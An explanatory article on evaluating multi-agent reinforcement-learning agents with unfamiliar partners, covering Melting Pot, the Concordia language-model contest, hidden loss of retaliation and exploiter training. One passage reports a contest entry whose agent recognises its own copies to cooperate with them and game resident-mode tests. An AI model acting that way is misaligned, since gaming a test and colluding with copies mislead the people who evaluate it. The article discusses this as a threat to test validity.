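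The designers also trained the background agents with reinforcement learning. They rewarded each one for a particular behaviour, such as firing the beam, and watched it for 10 to 30 episodes to check that it had learned that behaviour. For more complicated behaviour, they trained one agent to do several simple behaviours and wrote a short script to switch between them. One such agent in Cleanup cleans only while others are cleaning.

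The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the agents under test. In a game with N players, of whom m are focal, it is

F = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ 𝔼[ Rᵢ ]

Here Rᵢ is player i's return, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, so only focal players' returns count. 𝔼 averages over the chance events in an episode and the random choice of a policy for each player.

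Three kinds of scenario ask different questions about a group:

| Mode | Players | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Mostly focal agents | Whether the group's cooperation survives a few strangers |
| Visitor | Mostly background agents | Whether the agents can adapt to another group's conventions |
| Universalization | Copies of one focal agent | What happens if everyone behaves the same way |

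Some scenarios also mix the two populations in equal numbers.

One resident scenario tests directly for forgetting. In a game called Territory, nine players claim areas that give them a steady reward, and they can permanently remove each other with a beam. The scenario places eight focal agents with one aggressive visitor. Leibo and colleagues note that two groups might divide the territory equally fairly, but a group that had forgotten how to defend itself would do much worse against the visitor.

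Another scenario shows how a mismatched convention can turn into defection. Four background agents in Cleanup alternate between harvesting and cleaning every 250 steps, starting with harvesting. A focal agent that cooperates until others defect, and then defects for good, would stop cleaning at once and miss the background agents' turn to clean. Everyone would do better if it did the opposite task from the background agents in each period.

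### Specialists among strangers

Melting Pot penalizes groups that divide up the work, because it draws a policy for each focal place independently. Suppose seven agents train together in Cleanup and two of them do all the cleaning. In a scenario with four focal agents and three visitors that never clean, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or 26%. In the universalization mode, one policy fills all seven places. The chance that it is a non-cleaner is 5/7, or 71%, and then no apples grow. If it is a cleaner, all seven copies clean and may leave the apples uneaten.

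Leibo and colleagues chose this rule to favour agents that can take on whatever job needs doing. It penalizes groups that depend on specialists, and their results include an extreme case. In a game where agents carry molecules to keep two chemical cycles running, one group earned 237.9 per agent when its members played together but 1.5 when copies of a single member played together. A researcher who wants to test a fixed team should therefore also run the resident scenarios with the original team intact.

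### Agents trained on the group's reward

Training agents on the group's average reward removes the conflict between individual and collective interest, so it is an obvious way to get cooperation. Leibo and colleagues tested whether agents trained this way also cooperate with unfamiliar partners. For each of three learning methods, they compared agents rewarded individually with agents rewarded for the group's average return. Overall, the agents trained on group reward scored lower in the test scenarios, although they had often scored higher in training.

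Commons Harvest gives a clear example. The game has sixteen players, and in two scenarios some of them are visitors that harvest greedily and fire often. For V-MPO, one of the three learning methods, the average returns of the focal agents were:

| Trained on | No visitors | Two greedy visitors | Six greedy visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| Group reward | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

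The agents trained on group reward lost almost two-thirds of their return when two visitors were present, and with six visitors they did worse than the selfish agents. The other two methods produced the same pattern. The selfish agents' scores stayed steady, but this is hardly a sign of resilience, because even without visitors they earned only about a quarter as much as the cooperative group and so had little return to lose.

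The results from a prisoner's dilemma with eight players need even more care. Players collect tokens for cooperation or defection and then challenge each other. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Agents trained with A3C, another of the methods, earned:

| Players | Individual reward | Group reward |
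|---|---|---|
| Eight focal agents | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Six focal agents, two defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| One focal agent, seven unconditional cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| One focal agent, seven that turn to defection after two betrayals | 52.3 | 8.7 |

With two defectors present, the score of the agents trained on group reward dropped from 20.0 to 6.3, slightly below that of the selfish agents. This fits Leibo and colleagues' explanation that these agents had learned only to cooperate and so became easy to exploit. But the selfish agents' biggest advantage came from exploiting cooperators. In the third row, a rational visitor should defect, according to the scenario's description, so an agent that keeps cooperating there scores badly without being vulnerable to anything new.

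The gap in that row is much wider than the payoffs of 4 and 3 suggest, probably because the player who earns less in an encounter leaves the game for 200 steps. A defector always earns more than a cooperator it meets, so it can go on to the next cooperator while the first sits out.

Group reward did help in Cleanup, where only agents trained on it learned to keep the river clean. Four of these agents, trained with V-MPO, averaged 188.6 without visitors and still averaged 28.4 alongside three visitors that only harvested. The selfish agents averaged 0 in both cases. Each combination of game, learning method and reward was trained only once, so the general pattern across games and methods is more reliable than any single figure.

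### Checking for harm to others

An agent can earn a high focal per-capita return either by adapting well to strangers or by exploiting them. Leibo and colleagues therefore also measured the average return of the background players. On average, background players earned more when their partners had trained on group reward, even though those partners often earned less themselves. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where agents trained on group reward had failed to learn the task well and so did little to help the background players.

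The equality of the background players' returns can also be informative. In a version of the game of chicken, where a player gains by being aggressive towards a peaceful partner but both lose if both are aggressive, agents trained on group reward greatly raised the background players' average return but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think this happened because not every background player could find one of these generous agents to pair up with or exploit. They set negative returns to zero before calculating equality, since negative returns can produce impossible equality scores, but this treats a player with heavy losses the same as one that earned nothing.

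To tell whether visitors did harm, a researcher also needs to know what the background agents would have scored without them. One way to find out is to rerun the scenario with more background agents in the focal places. If seven unconditional cooperators score 20 each alongside an eighth cooperator but 12 each alongside the agent under test, the agent has lowered their scores by 8 points each, regardless of its own score.

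### What the Melting Pot contest rewarded

Twenty-three teams competed in a public contest on Melting Pot. The organisers tested the final entries on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen, usually for 80 episodes each. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later examined whether the best-scoring entries were also the most cooperative.

The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues started from 16 labels, removed duplicates and kept the seven whose presence went with lower scores. They then fitted a statistical model to each entry separately. For every scenario i and label j, the model has a factor

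λᵢⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario requires ability j, and ρ if it doesn't

and the predicted score is the product of all seven factors. The value θⱼ stands for the entry's ability j, and ρ, the base chance, reflects how well the entry does when a scenario does not call for an ability. Because the model multiplies the factors, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another.

Entries with higher scores tended to have higher base chances. They were also stronger in some abilities, but some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions. One of the stronger entries had a base chance of 0.84 and an estimate of 0.97 for acting as a visitor, but only 0.42 for reciprocity. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used hand-written rules for particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading entries may have gained much of their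 advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no benefit.

The estimates are easy to misread. Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as the probability of success when a scenario requires none of the abilities, but the model multiplies seven such factors, so a base chance of 0.80 gives a predicted score of 0.21, and 0.85 gives 0.32. Some labels also appear in only a few scenarios, and the model leaves out the substrate, so a low estimate for reciprocity could partly reflect poor play on the maps where reciprocity mattered. The analysis gives good reason not to treat the contest score as a measure of cooperation, but the individual ability estimates are much less certain.

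### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar contest for language-model agents, held in late 2024. The games took place in text, and another language model acted as game master, deciding what happened after each action. Agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played social dilemmas on a reality show.

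All agents ran on the same small open model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the program that controlled the model's memory and the questions it answered before acting, but they did not train the model. For two months they could test their agents on public scenarios and see the scores. The organisers then ran the final entries from 25 teams on held-out scenarios in resident and visitor modes. They designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides, which was meant to prevent high scores through exploitation.

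The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These results come from a small model from 2024 and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

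The contest is more useful for comparing two kinds of test. After the held-out scenarios, the organisers put the top five entries and the baseline into a cross-play round. They rated the agents in both rounds with Elo, a system from chess:

| Agent | Rating in held-out scenarios | Rating in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super Agent | 1566 | 1476 |
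| Taehun | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss Aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

An entry's Elo rating depends on the other entries in the pool, so only the order is comparable between the columns. Megamind led the first round, which used the held-out scenarios, but came last in cross-play, below the baseline. Taehun rose from fourth to first. Three other ranking methods also put Taehun first in cross-play but placed Megamind fourth, so Megamind's exact position is uncertain. The top five were close together in the first round, so some reshuffling was likely by chance. Even so, a researcher relying on the first round alone would have picked a different winner.

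### Partners nobody thought of

A test set can include only the behaviour its designers imagined and managed to build. Leibo and colleagues met this limit in a version of Commons Harvest where two agents have to guard a room together and share the apples inside. They wanted trustworthy partners but knew of no learning method that reliably produced them, so they trained agents with a penalty for crossing the middle of the room, so that each would stay on its own side and guard one entrance. The other background agents in this game are greedy and fire often. None of the scenarios includes a partner that shares for half the episode and then strips the room of apples, so a group could pass them all and still have no defence against one. Researchers can search for such weaknesses by training a partner to exploit the group.

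An agent can also do well by recognising the test. In resident scenarios, most of the players are copies from the same population. One team in the Concordia contest gave its agent a way to detect its own copies and cooperate with them. The agent finished only twentieth, but a better version could score highly in resident mode without being any better with strangers. Comparing resident and visitor scores would help to expose this.

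Repeated use makes a test set less informative even if nobody trains on it directly. Suppose a researcher tests 20 equally robust versions of an agent, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best score will be about 9 points above the true level on average, and the researcher will be tempted to keep that version and report its score. In the Concordia contest, teams made 878 submission attempts, and several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues accept that overfitting to the public scenarios may explain part of the poor final results. A second test set that nobody uses until all design choices are final avoids this problem, but only the first time it is used.

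### Finding when robustness was lost

Researchers usually run these tests once, on finished agents. Running them on successive checkpoints can also show when a group lost its ability to deal with outsiders. Agapiou and colleagues report both training and test scores as a function of training time. To look for a loss of robustness, a researcher could do the following:

1. Choose a small set of scenarios with contrasting partners, such as a greedy visitor, a group of unconditional cooperators and a group that takes turns.
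2. Freeze the partners and use the same ones for every checkpoint, so that any lasting change in the scores must come from the agents under test.
3. Record the returns of both populations, along with the relevant behaviour, such as shots fired at the visitor.
4. Plot each scenario separately next to the group's score without outsiders.

Here is how the results might look for a group in Commons Harvest that one greedy visitor joins:

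| Training episode | Apples per agent, no visitor | Apples per agent, with visitor | Visitor's apples | Hits on the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 90 | 60 | 12 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 88 | 70 | 11 |
| 4,000 | 101 | 62 | 190 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 35 | 270 | 0 |

The agents do equally well among themselves throughout training. Their harvest with the visitor begins to drop between episodes 3,000 and 4,000, just as they stop hitting the visitor. The drop reflects forgetting, because they could protect their apples earlier in training.

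With many checkpoints, a researcher can save time by testing the middle one first, then the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. This locates a loss among 100 checkpoints in about seven tests instead of 100. But it works only if the group never regains the ability after losing it. If the ability comes and goes, the search will find one of the drops and miss the others, so it is safer to start by testing widely spaced checkpoints across the whole run.

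If researchers run all 250 or so scenarios and each has a 5% chance of showing a drop by luck alone, about 12 will show one at any given checkpoint. It is therefore better to choose the most relevant scenarios in advance and require several failed tests in a row, as with a drop in the group's own score.

The pattern across scenarios can also help identify what changed. If scores fall only with the greedy visitor, the group has probably lost its defences. If they fall only with the turn-takers, the agents may have settled on a different schedule, and shifting the turn-takers' schedule by 250 steps would test this. If they fall with every partner but the group still does well alone, the agents may now depend on signals or routines that only they share. Cross-play between matching checkpoints from separate runs can test this, because the drop in score should grow as each run develops its own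 routines.

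## Why identical outcomes can hide an exploitable policy

In the last example, a Commons Harvest group kept collecting about 100 apples per agent while it lost its defence against a greedy visitor. This is latent exploitability, meaning exploitability that does not show in the outcomes agents reach with their usual partners. The argument that ordinary measurements can miss it has four premises:

1. Social outcome metrics depend only on what happens during play.
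2. Two policies that act alike in every situation they reach therefore get the same scores.
3. Where no partner defects, reward gives an agent little reason to keep its ability to retaliate.
4. That ability decides how the agent fares when a defector arrives.

If all four hold, a group can lose its defence with no change in any metric.

### How secure the premises are

The formulas for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace use only the rewards agents received and what they observed, so they don't measure what an agent would have done in situations that never came up. Adding more metrics of this kind, such as reward curves, counts of shots fired or the amount of cleaning in Cleanup, doesn't help because they also depend only on what happened. Policies that act the same in every situation that comes up during play must therefore score the same, apart from chance.

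The last premise follows from the ten-round totals given earlier, where tit-for-tat earned 9 points against a constant defector and always cooperate earned 0.

Only the premise about reward is open to doubt, because it depends on how often agents meet defection. If every partner plays tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player and a constant cooperator earn the same reward. If one partner in a hundred always defects instead, the tit-for-tat player averages 0.09 points more per ten-round game, out of nearly 30. Reward then favours retaliation, but random variation in returns could easily hide such a small difference.

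Even then, an agent doesn't lose an ability just because nothing rewards it. Something else has to change the policy, such as chance or the agent's updates in response to other situations.

### From tit-for-tat to always cooperate

Tit-for-tat and always cooperate both start by cooperating and always cooperate after the partner cooperates. They differ only in q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defects, which is 0 for tit-for-tat and 1 for always cooperate. Otherwise identical policies with q between 0 and 1 are versions of generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections.

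Suppose a run starts with tit-for-tat and q rises from one checkpoint to the next. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the long-run averages per round are:

| Checkpoint | q | Earns with any checkpoint of the run | Earns against a constant defector | Constant defector earns | Partner that defects every other round earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
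| 3 | 40% | 3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 70% | 3 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.55 |
| 5 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Any two of these checkpoints cooperate in every round, so every cell of the cross-checkpoint matrix is 3 for both players. The earlier matrix revealed the loss of retaliation only because that run began with a defector. A run that starts from a cooperative checkpoint, as Hao and colleagues' runs do, has no defector column in its matrix. Cross-play doesn't reveal the loss either if every run ends in this range.

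Agents saved at the start of training may not be useful defectors. The untrained agents in Perolat and colleagues' Commons Harvest runs showed no restraint, but they were too unskilled to harvest everything on the map. An archive that includes such agents could still lack a partner that harvests both greedily and well.

The table also shows that the result depends on which defector the agent faces. A single defection still gains 2 points, but the 3-point loss in the next round comes only with probability 1 − q. Occasional defection therefore raises the partner's score when 3(1 − q) is less than 2, or q is above one-third. Constant defection earns 1 + 4q, which exceeds 3 only when q is above one-half. At checkpoint 3, a researcher who tested only a constant defector would conclude that defecting against this agent doesn't raise a partner's score, although alternating between cooperation and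 defection would. Researchers can train an exploiter to search for such patterns without having to think of them first.

### Drift and collapse in evolving populations

Evolutionary game theorists have studied this route out of cooperation for decades. In their models, players copy strategies that earn more, and mutation occasionally introduces new ones. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call always cooperate a neutral mutant of tit-for-tat because the two strategies earn the same when no one defects. They use the term "indirect invasion" for the sequence in which such a mutant spreads by chance and this lets defectors invade.

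To find out how often this happens, they simulated players whose strategies could become arbitrarily complex. They recorded which strategies made up at least 90% of the population and classified a departure from an equilibrium as an indirect invasion if a neutral mutant had first made it possible. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of departures in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

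These figures cover changes in both directions, since a population of defectors can also change without affecting outcomes. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner, so among constant defectors it always defects. If it becomes common by chance, a strategy that opens with two cooperative moves can establish lasting cooperation with it. Until then, constant defectors and suspicious tit-for-tat players earn 1 point a round however they are paired, so unchanging low scores can hide a population that is ready to return to cooperation.

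García and van Veelen argue that for any equilibrium of the repeated game, however sophisticated the strategy, some sequence of mutants leads out of it. A neutral mutant makes it possible for another mutant to invade that could not have done so alone. The proof shows that such a path exists, but it doesn't establish how long a population will take to find it, which depends on which mutants appear and how often.

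### When retaliation has a price

The best-known demonstration of the cycle, *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005), involves more than drift. Its finite populations moved from always defect to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperate, and back to always defect. The average over time could still be entirely tit-for-tat, so a record of typical behaviour would suggest a stable, well-defended population.

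García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, note that Imhof and colleagues imposed a complexity cost on tit-for-tat. Constant cooperators avoid that cost, so selection favours them when everyone cooperates. The cycle therefore shows how a population can lose its defence, but it is not evidence that neutral drift is enough to cause that loss. García and Traulsen also caution that a model with only these three strategies overstates cooperation, since two of the three are cooperative. When they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, the difference in cooperation was modest but noticeable.

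Van Veelen and García (2012) found in *In and out of equilibrium II* that indirect invasions remained important when complexity costs were low enough, though the intermediate mutants were then only "almost neutral". The same could apply to trained agents if watching for defectors takes effort even when none appear. In Commons Harvest, an agent that watches its neighbours may collect apples a little more slowly. If it stopped watching, its reward would go up, and efficiency would improve slightly as the group became easier to exploit.

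Costs also affect whether cooperation returns. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* extends the analysis to infinite populations, where chance plays no part. With a cost on tit-for-tat and no mutation, always-defect takes over permanently. The paper reports that allowing just one strategy to mutate into one other can produce a lasting cycle, whichever two strategies are involved. This happens only for some combinations of cost and mutation rate, while others lead to a steady mixture with substantial cooperation or to permanent defection. An earlier model in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) produced swings that were sometimes periodic and sometimes highly irregular, so a researcher can't assume that a second collapse will take as long as the first.

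### Two learners instead of a population

In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, Galla (2011) replaced the population with two players who learn. Each player keeps a running score for three strategies, always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, and chooses strategies with higher scores more often. After observing a batch of the other player's choices, the player increments each strategy's score by the average payoff it would have earned against those choices. Older scores fade at a fixed rate.

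With perfect memory and very large batches, the players settled on always defecting. When memory faded moderately, they could reach a more cooperative mixture of all three strategies. Galla compares this fading to mutation because it stops any one strategy from gaining an overwhelming lead, so the players still use the others occasionally.

With smaller batches of ten observations between updates, the pair cycled between cooperation and defection indefinitely. Each player had only a rough estimate of what the other was doing, and the errors kept pushing the pair away from the mixture it would otherwise have settled on. The size of the swings is proportional to 1/√N for a batch of N observations, so players need four times as many observations to halve them. This suggests that training with small batches could destabilise cooperation even if the payoffs and the learning rule stay the same.

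This model also deducts 0.8 points per ten-round game for playing tit-for-tat. With Galla's payoffs, tit-for-tat earns more than always cooperate only if the other player chooses always defect in more than about 10% of games. Otherwise, learning favours always cooperate, which has no defence against defection.

Galla's learners also differ from most reinforcement learning agents in that they credit every strategy with the payoff it would have earned, including strategies they did not use. Most agents learn only from what they did and what followed, so they can't discover that retaliation would have earned more unless they sometimes retaliate.

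### Collapse from changing payoffs

Cooperation can also collapse because the game changes. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) uses the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs a player C and gives the partner a benefit B. With fixed payoffs, cooperative strategies quickly became dominant. When the payoffs could evolve too, with a higher benefit meaning a higher cost, defection took over.

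In their main example, B = 1.25C + 1.75. At first C is 1 and B is 3, so two cooperators earn 2 each per round. If C rises to 5, B rises to 8 and two cooperators earn 3 each. Evolution therefore favours the change, but it also makes defection more tempting. A constant defector earns Bq per round against a player that forgives with probability q, while a cooperator earns B − C. Defection pays when

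q > 1 − C/B

In the example, this limit falls from 0.67 to 0.375 while the reward for mutual cooperation rises. A player that forgives half of all defections is therefore safe at first but becomes exploitable without changing its behaviour.

This mechanism differs from neutral drift, and it can't explain a collapse in training when the rules and rewards are fixed. But a policy that passed a test against defectors under the old rewards may fail under new ones, so researchers who change the reward between stages of training need to repeat the test.

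### Frequent mutation can preserve retaliation

The strongest challenge to the premise about reward comes from models in which defectors never disappear. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) varied how often players in a donation game adopted a random strategy instead of comparing payoffs.

When mutation was rare, populations drifted from generous tit-for-tat towards always cooperating, and defectors then invaded. More frequent mutation kept a few defectors in the population, so generous players earned more than constant cooperators and the drift stopped. Mutation also helped cooperation recover after a collapse by regularly supplying enough generous players to establish themselves among defectors.

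The effect was large in a version with only three strategies, which were always defect, always cooperate and a tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections. In a population of 100, with a cost equal to 70% of the benefit, nearly everyone defected at mutation rates below about 0.4%. At rates between 2.5% and 6%, cooperation was around 90%. Much higher rates reduced cooperation again because random choice outweighed selection.

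Tkadlec and colleagues also replaced the always-cooperate strategy with a second copy of always-defect. Cooperation was then high at every sufficiently low mutation rate. This is good evidence that unconditional cooperators cause the collapse in their model, since removing them prevented it even though a larger share of new mutants were defectors.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended the work to larger populations. In a donation game where the cost was 95% of the benefit, a population of 1,000 under strong selection spent nearly all its time cooperating at mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%. It spent more time defecting than cooperating at mutation rates below 0.01%.

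In Nowak's results, the remedy's effect also depends on population size. In populations of 500 and 1,000, more mutation generally maintained or lengthened spells of cooperation, up to a point, but in populations of 100 it shortened them. Frequent mutation still raised the average in these smaller populations because it also shortened spells of defection.

Nowak measured the spells by putting average payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. A population entered the cooperative state when its average payoff rose above 0.9 and left when it fell below 0.7. Using two thresholds avoids counting small fluctuations as collapses, which would also be useful in a detection rule for training runs. But this method detects only the end of the process. Nowak found that cooperation typically ended because drift had made reciprocators too lenient, and that drift can continue for a long time without lowering the average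 payoff.

The two papers use "stable" in different senses. Tkadlec and colleagues write that in their setup "cooperation is generally stable", meaning that equilibria exist where everyone cooperates. Nowak writes that cooperation is "never fully stable", meaning that no population of cooperators lasts forever. Both statements can be true, and both fit García and van Veelen's proof that a way out always exists.

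### What separates the results

| Model | What changes | Unused retaliation costly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| García and van Veelen | Strategies, with rare mutation | No | Repeated collapse and recovery |
| Imhof and colleagues | Strategies, in a finite population | Yes | Cycles, sometimes almost always near tit-for-tat |
| Galla | Choices of two learners | Yes | Cycles when batches are small |
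| Stewart and Plotkin | Strategies and payoffs | No | Collapse as temptation grows |
| Tkadlec and colleagues | Strategies, with frequent mutation | No | High cooperation at intermediate rates |
| Nowak | Strategies, with frequent mutation and large populations | No | Cooperation nearly all the time |

The number of mutants per generation explains much of the disagreement. García and van Veelen's example runs had populations of 512 and 1,024 and a mutation rate of 0.01%, which gives about one mutant every 10 to 20 generations. Nowak's main runs had 1,000 players and a rate of 1%, or ten mutants per generation. A cooperative population in García and van Veelen's runs can go for many generations without meeting a defector, so nothing opposes the drift, whereas retaliation is regularly useful in Nowak's.

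The strategies available to mutants also matter. Nowak's mutants often had probabilities of cooperating close to 0 or 1, and the process worked much less well when those probabilities were spread evenly. A training run with a lot of random behaviour might therefore still lack the kind of defector that makes retaliation worthwhile.

### Exploration is not the same as mutation

Agents in reinforcement learning sometimes defect because they explore by taking random actions, but this may not preserve retaliation as mutation does in these models. A mutant may defect for the whole game, whereas an exploring agent usually defects for a single step and then returns to its normal policy.

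Accidental defections can reverse the incentive to retaliate. Suppose a tit-for-tat player defects once by accident. If its partner also plays tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round until another accident breaks the pattern. If the partner always cooperates, it loses 3 points once, and both then return to earning 3 a round. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes the same effect in evolving populations, where errors let players that always cooperate easily invade tit-for-tat because they avoid these alternating defections. Defectors can then invade in turn. A player therefore does better if it forgives isolated mistakes but retaliates against persistent defectors.

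Tkadlec and colleagues found that variation in behaviour can help even if players don't pass it on, so exploration could be useful without the random behaviour becoming a lasting strategy. Whether it is will depend on how long each departure lasts and what the partner does next. Weng and Lee's agents, which shared one network, cooperated less after training with more exploration, so adding randomness is not a safe general remedy.

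Many training runs also reduce exploration over time. Agents may then meet defection often while learning to cooperate and almost never afterwards. If exploration was maintaining their defence, the defence could start to weaken just as the metrics look most stable. Tests against a defector should therefore continue after exploration has fallen to its final level.

### Unused behaviour in a neural network

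In the evolutionary models, an agent's response to defection can change independently of its other responses. Some learning programs come close to this by storing a separate table entry for each situation. If no partner defects, such a program never updates its entry for defection, so its ability to retaliate does not drift.

In a neural network, the same weights help to determine the response to many situations. An update after a cooperative move can therefore change what the agent would do after a defection. A very small policy is enough to show this. Let the log-odds of cooperating (the logarithm of the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) be

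b + wx

where x is 1 if the partner has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. With b = −4 and w = 8, the agent cooperates 98% of the time after cooperation and 2% after defection.

Now suppose the partner doesn't defect for a long stretch, and ordinary gradient updates keep making cooperation more likely. Because x is 1 every time, each update raises b and w by the same amount. Once b has risen by 4, the agent would cooperate 50% of the time after a defection.

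The result changes if the network receives −1 instead of 0 after a defection. The same initial behaviour then requires b = 0 and w = 4. Updates still raise b and w equally, but the increases cancel out when x is −1, so the agent still cooperates only 2% of the time after a defection. Two agents that start with the same behaviour and have the same experience can therefore end up with different defences, only because they encode the partner's move differently.

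Weight decay, another training setting, can erode the defence in both versions. It shrinks every weight slightly at each update. If reward keeps the log-odds after cooperation at 4 and nothing else acts on the weights, both versions move towards b = 2 and w = 2. The agent then cooperates after a defection 88% of the time with the first encoding and 50% with the second, but its behaviour towards a cooperative partner doesn't change.

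Real networks have far too many weights for such a calculation, but the direction of change may not be random. A greedy neighbour in Commons Harvest looks much like a restrained one until it takes the last apple, so an agent that learns not to fire at restrained neighbours may also stop firing at greedy ones. Reward would then indirectly cause the agent to lose this response, through its training with restrained neighbours.

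Hao and colleagues' experiments with the reward predictor show that shared layers can affect cooperation, but the experiments measured only a visible loss of cooperation and did not test for a hidden loss of retaliation.

A more direct experiment would continue training copies of a cooperative agent that retaliates, using three different sets of partners. One set of copies would meet only cooperative partners, another would meet partners that make isolated mistakes, and a third would occasionally face a partner that defects for the whole episode. The researcher would regularly freeze each agent and test its response to defection. If retaliation faded in the first set but survived in the third, lack of exposure to defection would be the likely cause. The second set would show whether the mistakes partners make during ordinary exploration help preserve retaliation. Repeating the experiment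 with separate networks for responding to cooperation and to defection would show how much of the loss comes from shared weights.

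## Measuring exploitability by training an exploiter

To find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for, researchers freeze an agent and train a new one, the exploiter, to do as well as possible against the frozen agent. The definition of exploitability and the right objective for the exploiter depend on the kind of game.

### Exploitability in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Every such game has a value, v*, which is the average payoff a player gets when both play as well as possible. The best response to a policy π, written b(π), is the policy that earns the most against it, and in a zero-sum game it also leaves π with the least. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define a policy's shortfall as

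δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

where v(π, b(π)) is what π earns against its best response. The sum of both players' shortfalls is called NashConv, and exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A player that chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 points a round to a partner that always plays paper, so its shortfall is 0.25. The shortfall is 1 for a player that always chooses rock and 0 for one that mixes all three evenly. These last two players tie on average when they play each other, so their results against each other would not show that the one that always chooses rock is completely exploitable.

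### Two kinds of exploiter in a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, a partner can harm an agent without gaining anything. A partner that maximises its own reward may therefore behave quite differently from one that minimises the agent's. Over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, the averages per round are:

| Policy | Earns with a copy of itself | Earns against its best response | Best response earns | Earns against a harmful partner | Harmful partner earns |
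|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 2.97 | 3.02 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best response to tit-for-tat cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. A harmful partner defects in every round and earns almost 2 points a round less than the best response. Against always cooperate, the best response also defects in every round.

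A reward-maximising exploiter shows whether defecting would increase an agent's reward, so it is the better guide to whether other learners are likely to start defecting. If a partner might be malicious or faulty, a harmful exploiter is also useful because it shows the worst that could happen.

The result also depends on the baseline. Against a harmful partner, tit-for-tat scores 2.01 points a round less than it does in self-play, but only 0.01 less than the most a player can guarantee itself in this game, which is 1 point a round from always defecting. An agent that always defects has no shortfall on either baseline, so exploitability drops to zero when cooperation collapses into mutual defection. A researcher who tracked exploitability without the self-play score would mistake the collapse for an improvement.

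In the earlier example of a run that drifted from tit-for-tat to always cooperate, q was the probability of cooperating after the partner defects. The long-run averages against the two kinds of exploiter are:

| Checkpoint | q | Best response | Best response earns | Agent then earns | Agent earns against a harmful partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
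| 3 | 40% | Defects every other round | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 70% | Always defects | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 100% | Always defects | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The self-play score stays at 3 throughout. The harmful exploiter reveals a weaker defence at checkpoint 2, before defecting scores more than cooperating. At checkpoint 3, the best response lowers the agent's score by 0.9 points a round but gains only 0.1 over cooperating, and an exploiter that learns by trial and error could easily miss so small a gain.

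### Training an exploiter

Freezing the agent removes the moving target problem, because its behaviour becomes a fixed part of the exploiter's environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, express this as a change to the rules of the game. If T(s, a, a′) gives the next state when the exploiter takes action a and the agent takes a′ in state s, the exploiter faces

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, a′), with a′ drawn from the frozen policy

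Any method for training a single agent can then search for a best response:

1. Freeze a checkpoint and measure how it does in self-play.
2. Train a new agent against it for a fixed number of steps. For a harmful exploiter, use the frozen agent's reward with the sign reversed.
3. At regular intervals, switch off the exploiter's learning and exploration and record both players' payoffs.
4. Repeat with several random seeds and keep the most successful exploiter. Score it again in fresh episodes, since the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.
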